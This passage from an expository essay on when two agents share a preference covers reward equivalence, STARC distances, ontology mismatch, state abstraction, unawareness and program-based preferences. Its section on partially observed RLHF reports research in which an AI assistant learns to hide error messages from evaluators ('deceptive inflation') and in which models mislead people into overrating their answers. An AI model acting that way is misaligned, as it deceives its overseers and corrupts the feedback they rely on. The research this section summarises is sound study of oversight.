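with α positive. This is the familiar test for utility functions, with states in the place of outcomes. Potential shaping has almost disappeared, because the added term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) normally depends on two states, and a reward that depends on only one can absorb it only if Φ is the same everywhere. To compare two functions, Amin and Singh move the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. For instance, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and equivalent functions become identical.

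The procedure for finding the rewards starts with a knockout tournament. The experimenter arranges the states in pairs and builds an environment in which the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. The state it settles in is at least as good as the other. With eight states, three environments find a best state, and three more find a worst. In later environments, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there permanently and a gamble that puts it permanently in the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern would have measured the traveller's liking for Bangkok in the same way. Each of these environments halves the uncertainty about all the remaining states at once, so ten place every state on the scale from worst to best to within a thousandth. Sixteen environments are therefore enough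 for eight states, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

The procedure can't identify an agent that is indifferent between all states. Such an agent may do anything, including what an agent with strong preferences would do, so no experiment can rule out indifference. The third-agent criterion avoids this problem if P(A, C) contains every policy the judge permits, because an indifferent judge is the only kind that permits every policy.

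A real experimenter can rarely build whatever environment they like, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only put up walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square y and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. The experimenter can tell these cases apart by moving the walls, for example if the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used only a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the square where it was least accurate.

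### How far two preferences differ

Someone who has copied a preference imperfectly will want to know how much harm the errors could do. The size of the difference between the original rewards and the copied ones doesn't show this. If Lotte multiplied all her rewards by a thousand, the numbers would change a lot but the advice would stay the same. If she instead divided them all by a thousand, then reversing their signs would barely change the numbers but would reverse the advice.

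*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", defines a family of distances that avoid both problems. One version works as follows.

1. Choose any policy π, and let V(s) be its value from state s onwards. Replace the reward for each action by E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s), which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. This removes the effects of potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
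2. Treat the results as a list of numbers and divide it by its length, the square root of the sum of the squares. This removes the scale.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two judges' lists.

If π is to stay at home, the first step gives Lotte 9 for driving to the mill, 5 for driving to town and 0 for staying. Milan gets the same three numbers, so his distance from Lotte is 0. Nora gets 9, −1 and 0. Dividing Lotte's numbers by √106 and Nora's by √82 gives roughly (0.87, 0.49, 0) and (0.99, −0.11, 0). Nora's distance from Lotte is half the distance between these two lists, or about 0.30. A judge who wanted the exact opposite of what Lotte wants would be at a distance of 1.

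The distance has a guarantee. Write J₁ and J₂ for the values that two judges assign to policies, and suppose the second judge likes π₂ at least as well as π₁. Then there is a constant U, which doesn't depend on the reward functions, such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the first judge's *regret* if somebody takes the second judge's advice and switches from π₁ to π₂. For example, Nora would have the carter stay at home rather than go straight to town, which is 5 points worse for Lotte on a scale from 0 to 9. The formula puts an upper bound on this regret. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some switch would cause large regret. The distance is zero exactly when the judges rank all policies alike, and any other measure with both bounds can differ from this one only by constant factors.

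Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier measures. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movements, the distances had to be estimated from samples. The estimated distance was about 0.90 between a reward function and its shaped copy, whose true distance is 0, and about 1.71 between a function and its exact opposite (without the halving). The estimates put the reward functions in the right order, but they could not be used to tell whether two preferences are exactly the same.

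STARC distances also depend on the environment. The distance between the two judges of the walker is 0 if the boots slip and 1 if they don't. So, strictly speaking, a STARC distance measures how much two judges differ about one particular third agent. EPIC doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives no bound on regret like the one above.

### One set of states

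All of these results assume that both judges use the same states. Amin and Singh let the actions, transition probabilities and discount rate vary freely, but both reward functions must still assign a number to each state in the same set. Lotte and Nora disagree about what a load of unground grain is worth, but they both know what grain is and assign a number to its sale.

The ewe's owner and Ines share no such list, so no potential function could turn his rewards into hers, and the distance between their rewards is undefined. Even saying that they have the same optimal policy assumes that they share a set of states, because a policy assigns an action to each state.

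One could try to write both reward functions in terms of the third agent's states, such as home, mill and town for the carter, since the judges are supposed to advise C in C's own situation. A judge whose ontology contains only particles would have to work out which arrangements of particles count as a carter at a mill, and how much each is worth, before it could advise him.

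## How a judge with a simpler ontology goes wrong

whpearson doubted that the formula solved the ontology problem, because people with simple ontologies would be judging what people with complex and accurate ones should do. For example, the ewe's owner, who believes in witchcraft, would be judging the vets. Nesov answered that programs don't differ in ontology. One could also try to translate preferences or give the judge more knowledge. How well any of these responses works depends on what is wrong with the judge, since an ontology can be "simple" in several ways.

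### Missing information, missing concepts and false concepts

Karl, the vets' apprentice, lacks only information. He knows the list of diseases, so he can still say that a vet should give the drug after finding disease 4 and wait after finding disease 3.

A farm boy who knows only that ewes can be healthy or sick lacks the concepts to tell one illness from another. He can't give the two vets separate instructions, because each has a sick ewe, and to him that is the same state. Showing him the examination results wouldn't help, because he wouldn't understand them.

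The ewe's owner has a false concept. He sorts ewes into bewitched and not bewitched, but nothing in the world corresponds to the difference.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, makes a similar distinction between the ways a machine can revise its picture of the world. Some revisions only change how detailed the picture is, as when physicists replaced atomic theory with subatomic theory. Others leave the machine with what he calls a warrantless goal, such as finding his sister when he has no sister. More detail about atoms may help a machine whose goal concerns atoms, but it can't help a machine whose goal is to find someone who doesn't exist. Pärnpuu concludes that people have been treating several problems, some much harder than others, as one.

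### Two healers and a doctor

Suppose 60% of fevers are bacterial and 40% are viral. A drug gives a patient with a bacterial fever ten extra days of good health, but takes five days away from a patient with a viral fever. Rest has no effect on a bacterial fever and gives a patient with a viral fever five extra days.

| | Bacterial (0.6) | Viral (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 10 | −5 | 4 |
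| Rest | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Rosa, a village healer, wants patients to have as many healthy days as possible. She has never heard of bacteria or viruses and knows only "fever". From long experience she knows that the drug gains four healthy days on average and rest gains two, so she prescribes the drug for every fever.

Stefan, a doctor, wants exactly what Rosa wants, and he can tell the fevers apart. He prescribes the drug for bacterial fevers and rest for viral ones. This gains an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 days, twice as many as Rosa's rule.

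Tilda, another healer, also knows only "fever". She wants the healers' guild to earn as much silver as possible. The guild earns four coins when a patient takes the drug and two when a patient rests, whatever the illness, so she too prescribes the drug.

Let C be a nurse with a feverish patient. She may or may not have a test result.

| Judge | C has no test result | C knows the fever is bacterial | C knows the fever is viral |
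|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | drug | drug | drug |
| Stefan | drug | drug | rest |
| Tilda | drug | drug | drug |

The criterion implies that Rosa and Stefan have different preferences and that Rosa and Tilda have the same one. Both results are wrong. If Rosa and Tilda learned to tell the fevers apart, Rosa would start prescribing rest for viral fevers, while Tilda would keep prescribing the drug.

If we try to be fair to Rosa by asking only about nurses whose state she can describe, she no longer disagrees with Stefan. But Stefan then agrees with Tilda too, so all three seem to share a preference. A question about a nurse who works for free would distinguish Tilda from the others, because everybody in the example can describe money. But if Tilda's aims had differed from Rosa's only over how to treat viral fevers, neither healer could have described a case on which they disagreed.

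Two judges with the same aim and the same simple ontology can still disagree. In a valley where only 40% of fevers are bacterial, the drug gains an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 day, and rest gains 0.6 × 5 = 3 days. A healer trained there would prescribe rest for every fever. She and Rosa would give the same nurse opposite advice, and neither could explain why they disagree, because both can describe the patient only as having a "fever".

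A false concept can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose Uta also wants her patients to have as many healthy days as possible, but believes that a red spirit causes some fevers and a white spirit causes the rest. She uses the moon to decide which spirit caused a fever, then prescribes the drug if it was the red one and rest if it was the white. If the moon has nothing to do with fevers and she blames each spirit half the time, her patients gain (4 + 2)/2 = 3 days on average, one fewer than Rosa's. Uta would have to give up her spirits as well as learn about viruses, but she could do both without changing her aim. If she instead wanted to drive out the red spirit, she would have nothing left to aim at, like the machine looking for Pärnpuu's sister.

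### When simplification is harmless

Stefan also simplifies, by putting many strains of bacteria under one name, but this doesn't make him a bad judge as long as the strains need the same treatment. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out which simplifications are safe. In their terms, a *state abstraction* is a rule that maps the states of a detailed model to the states of a simpler one. Rosa's ontology is a state abstraction that maps both bacterial and viral fevers to "fever".

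In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman combined earlier proposals and identified five types of abstraction. Each type has a condition that any two merged states must satisfy, according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The table lists the types from the strictest condition to the most lenient, following the summary by Walsh, Li and Littman in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

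| What merged states must have in common | Is the best plan in the simpler model always best in the detailed one? |
|---|---|
| the reward for each action and the chances of what happens next | yes |
| the value of each action under every policy | yes |
| the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes |
| the best action | no |

Rosa's abstraction fails even the most lenient condition, because bacterial and viral fevers have different best treatments. For Tilda, the same abstraction meets the strictest condition, because the amount each treatment earns the guild doesn't depend on the illness (assuming the guild earns nothing later). Whether an ontology is too simple can therefore depend on the preference. This complicates a test of preferences, because someone who doesn't yet know what a judge wants can't check whether the judge's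 ontology is adequate.

Merging states with the same best action can lead to a bad plan, because earlier decisions can affect which of those states occurs. Suppose a patient has a dirty wound. The infection will be mild if the nurse cleans the wound and severe otherwise, but cleaning loses the patient one day. The drug is the best treatment for both infections, but it gains ten days if the infection is mild and only two if it is severe. Cleaning the wound therefore gains 10 − 1 = 9 days, and leaving it alone gains 2. A judge who merges the infections because both call for the drug has to give them a single value, v. To this judge, cleaning the wound is worth v − 1 and leaving it alone is worth v, so the judge tells the nurse not to clean it.

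Requiring the best action to have the same value prevents this mistake, but only for a fixed set of options. Suppose the drug gains ten days for both marsh fever and river fever, rest gains six days for marsh fever and none for river fever, and cold baths gain three days for either. A judge who merges the two fevers gives good advice to every nurse who has the drug. But a nurse who has run out of it and can offer only rest or baths should let marsh-fever patients rest and bathe the others, and the judge can't tell her this without distinguishing the fevers.

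A stricter abstraction merges states only if each action has the same value in them under every policy. It would have kept these fevers separate, because some policies never use the drug. But even fevers that respond the same way to every existing treatment may respond differently to a new one. The third-agent criterion covers every possible C, so the judge needs every distinction that matters to any of them.

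Walsh and colleagues propose something similar on a smaller scale. They solve a sample of related problems and keep every feature of the states that matters in at least one of them. In a small grid world, each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Merging states that share a best action keeps only the horizontal position, and the resulting plans are not optimal. If the merged states must also share the value of that action, both positions are kept and the plans are optimal. The guarantee for new problems requires a large sample, and Walsh and colleagues warn that the kept features may not be enough for an unusual new problem.

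### Judges who are unaware of a distinction

It has never occurred to Rosa to ask whether a fever is viral. Partition models can't represent this, because their agents always know what they don't know. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that standard state spaces rule out any nontrivial form of unawareness. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) therefore replaces the single set of states with several, each with its own vocabulary.

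Two sets are enough for the fever example:

- a richer one, {bacterial fever, viral fever, no fever}, and
- a poorer one, {fever, no fever}.

A *projection* r maps each state in the richer set to a state in the poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express:

r(bacterial fever) = r(viral fever) = fever.

In *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013), Burkhard Schipper connects this to Savage's remark that one state of a smaller world corresponds to a set of states of the larger one.

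For each agent and each state, a function Π gives the states the agent considers possible, and these may belong to a poorer set than the actual state does. If the fever is in fact viral, then

Π_Stefan(viral fever) = {viral fever},
Π_nurse(viral fever) = {bacterial fever, viral fever},
Π_Rosa(viral fever) = {fever},

where the nurse has heard of both kinds of fever but has no test result. The nurse doesn't know that the fever is viral, and she knows that she doesn't know. Rosa doesn't know either of these things, which is what it means to be unaware. In the state "fever", the claim that the fever is viral is neither true nor false. As *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) points out, an event and its negation typically don't cover all the states in such a model.

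The model also explains why Rosa misjudges other people. From the state "fever", she can picture Stefan's knowledge only in her own vocabulary or a poorer one. She can't see that he knows more about the patient than she does, so she has no reason to defer to him as Karl would defer to the vets under Samet's principle. She sees a doctor who gives the drug to some feverish patients and not to others, for no reason she can express. She may well conclude that he is careless or wants something else.

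We can also add preferences to the model. According to *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), Schipper gives each agent a ranking of acts for each level of awareness. Rosa would then have one ranking now and another after hearing of viruses. To decide whether she shares a preference with Stefan, we would have to say when rankings at different levels of awareness count as the same preference.

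Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, stays closer to the standard model. He uses a single set of states, some of which leave questions open, and shows that slightly weakening one axiom is enough to avoid the 1998 impossibility result.

The model of Heifetz and colleagues fits missing concepts better than false ones. Each state in Rosa's vocabulary is one of Stefan's states with some detail removed, but removing details from a description of a ewe's disease never yields "bewitched". Adding witchcraft to the richest vocabulary still wouldn't let the owner be certain that his ewe is bewitched when it isn't, because agents in this model can know only what is true.

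### Inferring what someone with fewer concepts wants

An observer with a better ontology can make the opposite mistake. Someone who watches Rosa give the drug to viral patients, and doesn't realize she can't tell the fevers apart, may conclude that she wants these patients to stay ill. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a person standing in a bike lane. To an observer who assumes the person knows about the lane, the person seems to want to be hit by a bicycle.

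Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people plan with an accurate model of their surroundings, T. Rane and colleagues instead infer a person's simplified model T̃ together with their rewards R. Given an observed path ζ,

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

A strange path can be evidence that the aim is strange, or that the aim is ordinary and the person's picture of the world is missing something.

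They also give an upper limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring the simplified model. The limit is γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the probabilities in T and T̃, where R_max is the size of the largest reward. With a discount rate of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor is 90, so a difference of 0.1 would allow a loss of 9. If the difference is above about 0.22, the limit exceeds 20, which is the most that any two policies can differ in value. The limit shows that the loss could be large but not that there will be one, so their simulations are more informative.

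In the simulations, a walker in a maze heads for a pink or a yellow goal. Blocks stand in the way, but the walker can pass through the light blue notches in some of them. The walker either knows about the notches or treats every block as solid, and prefers either pink or yellow, which gives four scenarios with three mazes each. A walker who prefers pink but doesn't know about the notches reaches the pink goal in only one maze, because that goal seems walled in in the other two. A learner that inferred only rewards was confident that this walker preferred yellow. A learner that inferred both the rewards and the walker's picture of the maze correctly concluded that the walker preferred pink. The two learners did about equally well when the walker understood the notches.

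Rane and colleagues then told 100 people that some walkers might not notice the notches, and showed them the same paths. In the hard scenario, 70% correctly judged that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three. People's judgments correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that modelled the walker's concepts and at 0.757 with those of the other learner, but each correlation rests on only four data points. The experiment shows that most people can allow for somebody else's missing concept after a hint, but not how often they would do so without one.

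The researchers knew in advance which concept might be missing and built it into the learner. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that humans and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. In the maze, though, the observer has every concept the walker has and one more, whereas the 2010 objection concerns Rosa's judgment of Stefan, where the judge lacks the concept.

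### Evaluators who see only part of what an AI does

AI companies often put people in this position. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and developers train the system to behave as those people prefer. The human evaluator is the judge and the AI system is C. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when evaluators see only part of what the system does. It assumes that an evaluator uses what she sees to form beliefs about what happened, and tends to favour whichever behaviour has the higher expected value given those beliefs.

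In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI assistant installs software and can suppress error messages. If the evaluator sees no message, the installation may have failed silently, or the assistant may never have attempted it. If she isn't suspicious enough, training will teach the assistant to hide its errors, a fault they call *deceptive inflation*. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, and a suspicious evaluator teaches the assistant to print long reports that she would rather not read. They call this *overjustification*. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees, a system that is optimal by her feedback but not by her real values will show at least one of these faults, compared with a system that is optimal by her real values but not by her feedback.

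A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could correct for some of this, but not always for all of it. Lang and colleagues prove that such feedback determines the evaluator's values only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, which consists of all the changes to her values that cancel out under her beliefs. The healers are an example. To turn Rosa's values into Tilda's, we subtract 6 from the value of the drug for a bacterial fever and add 9 for a viral one, and we add 2 to the value of rest for a bacterial fever and subtract 3 for a viral one. For an evaluator who puts the chance of a bacterial fever at 60%, the average changes are

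0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 9 = 0 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.

If this evaluator never sees a test result, her feedback will be the same whether she has Rosa's values or Tilda's, however much she gives. She knows about both kinds of fever, so unlike Rosa she could say what she would want in each case, but only if someone asked her.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings, using an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three settings, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because the feedback was ambiguous. In the fourth setting, the ambiguity led to the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) also cites some evidence from real people. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues,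 language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

Limited expertise can mislead an evaluator who sees everything. Someone may read every line of a proof and still not be able to tell whether it is correct. To allow for this, Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, the things an evaluator cares about. They write λ(ξ) for the features that a course of events ξ really has and ε(o) for the features that the evaluator believes are present when she sees o. If R is the value she gives to each feature, then the true value of ξ and her rating of o are

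G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) · R_ω and G_O(o) = Σ ε_ω(o) · R_ω,

where each sum runs over all features ω. They prove that her ratings determine G if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o), with weights that may be negative.

The features "a bacterial patient gets the drug" and "a viral patient gets the drug" have values r₁ and r₂. An evaluator who sees an untested patient take the drug has the belief (0.6, 0.4) and gives a rating of 4. From this we can infer only that 0.6r₁ + 0.4r₂ = 4, which fits both Rosa's values (10 and −5) and Tilda's (4 and 4). If the evaluator then sees the drug given to a patient she believes has a bacterial fever, her belief is (1, 0). If she gives a rating of 10, then r₁ is 10 and r₂ must be −5.

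This works even if she is wrong about the second patient, provided we know what she believed. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew about this mistake could have credited the evaluators' praise to grasping the ball, which was what the evaluators wanted.

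The result depends on knowing which features the evaluator uses. If Rosa's feature is "healthy days", she believes the drug gains four of them and rates it 4, so each day is worth 1 to her. The drug's true value for a viral fever is then −5, as it is for Stefan. If her feature is "the drug for a fever", the drug's value is 4 for every patient, as it is for Tilda. Rosa's ratings are the same either way. Lang and Forré take the features as given, but acknowledge that nobody has an explicit specification of the features a human uses. They report no experiments.

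## Comparing programs instead of pictures of the world

Nesov answered whpearson's objection by saying that programs don't differ in ontology, because each works only with its own computations. We may interpret some of those computations as thoughts about fevers or spirits, but the program only receives inputs and produces outputs. If Rosa and Stefan are both programs, perhaps we can compare their preferences without asking what either thinks the world contains.

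Nesov called this approach *ontological boxing*. It treats an agent as software on an ordinary computer, cut off from everything except its inputs and outputs, so nobody needs to know the physics of the outside world. He thought the box needed a rigid boundary, which a brain doesn't have, because people do some of their thinking outside their heads and irrelevant low-level events disturb the computations inside. He said an emulated spaceship would work, and its preference would be about what should be done on the ship in each of its possible states.

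### Ranking the strategies

Nesov explained the method to Wei Dai in April 2010. A boxed agent's *syntactic preference* is a ranking of all the strategies it could follow. Suppose a program receives 0 or 1 and answers with 0 or 1. It has two possible answers to each of two inputs, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. Here they are, from best to worst according to one possible preference.

| Rank | Strategy | Answer to 0 | Answer to 1 |
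|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copy the input | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | reverse the input | 1 | 0 |

Four strategies can be ranked in 4! = 24 ways, or 75 if we allow ties, so a program of this size has 75 possible syntactic preferences. Two such programs have the same preference if they rank the strategies the same way, whatever the zeros and ones stand for.

The ranking includes strategies that the program doesn't follow. A program with this preference might always answer 1, because of a fault or because it can't work out anything better. It would then fall short of its own preference, and Nesov wanted his definition to allow this.

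For larger programs, nobody could write the ranking down. A program that reads ten binary digits before giving a one-digit answer has 1,024 inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ strategies, a number with 309 digits. Nesov therefore thought of a preference as something one can compute a strategy from, with more computation producing better strategies.

### Putting the program back into a world

The next step is to interpret the ranking, as logicians interpret a formal theory by saying what its symbols refer to in some mathematical structure. A *world program* simulates a world that contains the agent. It supplies the agent's inputs and computes the effects of the agent's outputs.

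In one world program, the agent controls the door of a henhouse. The input is 0 by day and 1 from dusk, and an output of 1 shuts the door. In another, the agent controls a gate that drains a millpond. The input is 1 when the river is high, and an output of 1 opens the gate.

| Strategy | Henhouse | Millpond |
|---|---|---|
| copy the input | hens fed and safe | mill runs, meadow dry |
| always 1 | hens safe but hungry | mill stops, meadow dry |
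| always 0 | hens fed, then eaten by a fox | mill runs, meadow floods |
| reverse the input | hens hungry, then eaten | mill stops, meadow floods |

Nesov proposed placing the agent in every possible world program. Each strategy then produces a list of outcomes, one for each world, so ranking strategies means ranking these lists. This doesn't require deciding whether any of the simulated worlds is the real one.

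Using world programs assumes that a program could simulate any world the agent might care about, which would be false if physics turned out to be uncomputable. Nesov later gave up this assumption. He said that we can't know in advance what a preference is about, and he replaced world programs with the more general structures that logical theories describe.

The same ranking can also fit opposite aims. Imagine that a friend of the fox controls another henhouse and has exactly the reverse of the hen-keeper's preferences about the hens. The door of this henhouse is wired backwards, so 1 opens it and 0 shuts it. Copying the input shuts the hens in by day and lets them out at night, which is the best outcome for the fox's friend. "Always 1" leaves the door open, which is second best, "always 0" comes third, and reversing the input, which keeps the hens fed and safe, comes last. So the hen-keeper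 and the fox's friend have the same syntactic preference.

Richer inputs would help to distinguish the hen-keeper from the fox's friend. If both could read a wiring diagram showing a normally wired door, the hen-keeper would shut the door at dusk and the fox's friend would leave it open. But what each does before seeing a diagram depends on its initial beliefs about the wiring. A ranking of strategies therefore combines an agent's aim with its starting beliefs. Two paperclip maximizers with different initial hunches about the iron ore would have different syntactic preferences, even though both want only paperclips. If they had the same initial beliefs and differed only in what they had seen, their rankings would match, since what an agent has seen is part of its input.

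The programs being compared also need matching inputs and outputs. A human receives nerve signals, while a robot may receive pixels from a camera, so they have no strategies in common to rank. In another discussion, a commenter pointed out that two programs with the same preference might represent their inputs differently. Even if the programs could read each other's source code, which the commenter thought would solve the problem, they would still have to work out which pixels correspond to which nerve signals. Comparing utility functions raised a similar problem with outcomes, but a program's inputs and outputs can at least all be examined.

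### Why no general test for sameness exists

Even with identical inputs and outputs, it may be impossible to find out whether two preferences are the same. Nesov expected this question to be uncomputable in general, like whether two programs always give the same output. He added that the programs to compare would be "some constructions of" the agents rather than the agents themselves.

Two programs each control a henhouse door and keep count of the days they have been running. The first shuts the door every evening. The second does too, except on day n if n is an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. The programs behave identically every day if and only if no such number exists. That no such number exists is Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

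No single method can settle every case, though one could hope to settle each with enough ingenuity. Given any program M, we can build a door program Q that works as follows.

1. On the evening of day n, Q runs M for n steps.
2. If M has stopped by then, Q leaves the door open.
3. If M is still running, Q shuts the door.

Q shuts the door every evening if and only if M never stops. A general method for deciding whether Q always behaves like the ordinary door program would therefore decide whether any given program M ever stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no program can do this for every M.

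Henry Rice generalized the result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some computable functions have a property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property. Some programs always give the same answers as the hen-keeper and others don't, so no program can decide in every case whether a given program does.

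There is an asymmetry between finding that two programs differ and finding that they are the same. We can run both on day 1, then day 2, and so on. If they ever give different outputs, the matter is settled, but a million days of agreement don't show that they will agree tomorrow. (This assumes that each program eventually answers. If one of them says nothing for a year, it may be stuck or merely slow, so we may not even be able to confirm a difference.)

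We can still prove in special cases that two programs behave the same way. Exact copies give the same outputs, and if there are only two possible inputs, we can try both. We can also write one program so that it is bound to match another. Nesov pointed out that one can translate a program into another machine language without knowing what it does, and still be sure that the translation does the same thing. The C compiler CompCert does this in practice, and comes with a machine-checked proof that the programs it translates keep their behaviour.

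The designer of an AI would need only one successful translation, not a general test. rwallace doubted that the analogy helped. People test and debug a compiler on a series of simpler programs before they trust it with a complex one, and rwallace considered AI far harder than writing a compiler. Nesov replied that a few representative test cases could be enough if both languages were well specified. That is a reasonable answer for machine languages, which have written specifications, but nobody has a similar specification for how a human brain encodes a preference.

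### Wei Dai's objections

Dai thought the approach was worth exploring but saw serious problems with it. One was that his own preferences seemed to depend on the ultimate nature of reality. He believed that reality consisted of all possible mathematical structures, but he wouldn't know what he preferred until he had worked out exactly what that meant. He asked what would happen if somebody extracted his preference before then.

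Nesov answered that designers of a Friendly AI should "be lazy" and leave as many problems as possible to the AI. The AI would investigate the nature of reality in the same sense that Dai would. Even if Dai doesn't yet know what he prefers, he may know how he would want to find out, and that process defines his preference. In the same way, "the smallest prime with a million digits" defines a number before anybody has calculated it.

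The answer works if Dai's way of investigating leads to a definite result. But some people are persuaded by whichever argument they hear first, and would end up with different preferences depending on the order they read in. For them, we would have to choose an order or find out which one they would endorse.

Dai also asked how Nesov would separate true preferences from the effects of limited computing power and of errors in hardware or software. An agent works out its strategy as well as it can from a preference about the real world. If we look only at the strategy, we may treat the agent's mistakes as part of what it wants.

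Nesov replied that human preference is largely about consequences in the world, which includes an agent's hardware. A machine with a human's preference would therefore take care of its hardware, since a fault could lead to bad consequences. It could also move to better hardware and safely discard the old. This explains how a machine that already has the right preference would deal with faults, but it doesn't answer Dai's question, which was how to get the right preference out of a human who makes mistakes.

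In an exchange with Nesov, cousin_it said that people's whims are all we can observe and doubted that there was a single correct way to make them coherent. Nesov compared the whims to a noisy signal. Noise isn't part of the signal just because it is present, and if he realizes he has made an error, he would prefer that nobody counted his mistaken response as correct. cousin_it asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading distorts. Nesov said he didn't understand market prices well enough to use the analogy. The challenge is still a good one, because one can't call anything noise without some idea of the signal.

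Dai still worried that the method might only pass the problem on, because the AI might build exact simulations of people who would then build another AI to work out their preferences, and so on. Nesov replied that the AI would look for the best strategy by the human's preference, and do so better than the human could, rather than do what a human does. At a minimum, he said, it would have to keep the preference from drifting, so that the problem stayed fixed even if solving it took "the rest of eternity". This removes the regress only if the AI starts with a definition of the preference that doesn't consist of asking the human to work it out again.

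### Getting from a program to its preference

Nesov conceded that he had never described a way to extract a preference from a human. Another commenter had at first taken him to mean that one should simply copy a human's strategy, but concluded that he had explained only what kind of thing a preference is, not how to find an agent's preference by analysing its program. Nesov agreed. When Dai asked for at least an outline of such an analysis, Nesov said his ideas were too vague to be worth sharing.

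Dai then asked why this would be easier than writing down our preferences ourselves, in terms of the real world, and suggested ways to deal with the change of ontology. Nesov thought human preferences were too detailed to write down by hand. He also said that programs and strategies, unlike "all mathematical structures", are at least well understood, though he admitted it wasn't clear what to do with them next.

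Dai wasn't convinced that people would need the full detail. Someone with all the complexity of human values might still be willing to give up every other goal to fill the universe with pleasure. A very simple definition would be enough for that person. Nesov asked how anyone could know a simplified definition was good enough. His question is fair, but it applies equally to the output of an extraction method that nobody has checked.

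Nesov suspected that a strategy alone doesn't determine a preference. Many programs can follow the same strategy, so defining a program's preference may require examining how it computes its outputs as well as what they are. Once defined, the preference can still be a ranking of strategies that ignores how they are computed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour is not enough. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits an observed policy π if

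p(R) = π.

Suppose a program controls a normally wired henhouse door and keeps it shut day and night. At least four pairs fit.

| What the program wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| hens fed and safe | takes the best strategy that ignores the light |
| the door shut as much as possible | takes the best strategy |
| the door open as much as possible | takes the worst strategy |
| nothing | keeps the door shut whatever it wants |

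Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and returns the observed policy. Watching the program in more environments doesn't help, because an agent that maximizes R and an agent that minimizes −R behave identically in every environment. Amin and Singh could recover rewards from behaviour in well-chosen environments only because they assumed that the agent always acts optimally.

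One might expect simplicity to rule out the sillier explanations. Let K be the length of the shortest program that describes something. Any pair that fits allows us to compute the policy, so the policy can't take much longer to describe than the pair:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Conversely, if we have a description of the policy, only a little more code is needed to describe a planner p_π that always returns it. We can pair this planner with a reward function that is zero everywhere, so

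K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c′.

The constants c and c′ depend on the programming language but not on the agent. Putting the two lines together,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c + c′.

So the explanation that the agent wants nothing is always within a fixed number of bits of the simplest explanation, and so is the explanation that the agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair of planner and reward (p, R) we would regard as true for a human is probably much more complex, because it also has to specify which human choices are mistakes. Even if the true pair were the simplest, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back would add only a few bits. A machine that adopted −R would aim for the outcome the human considers worst.

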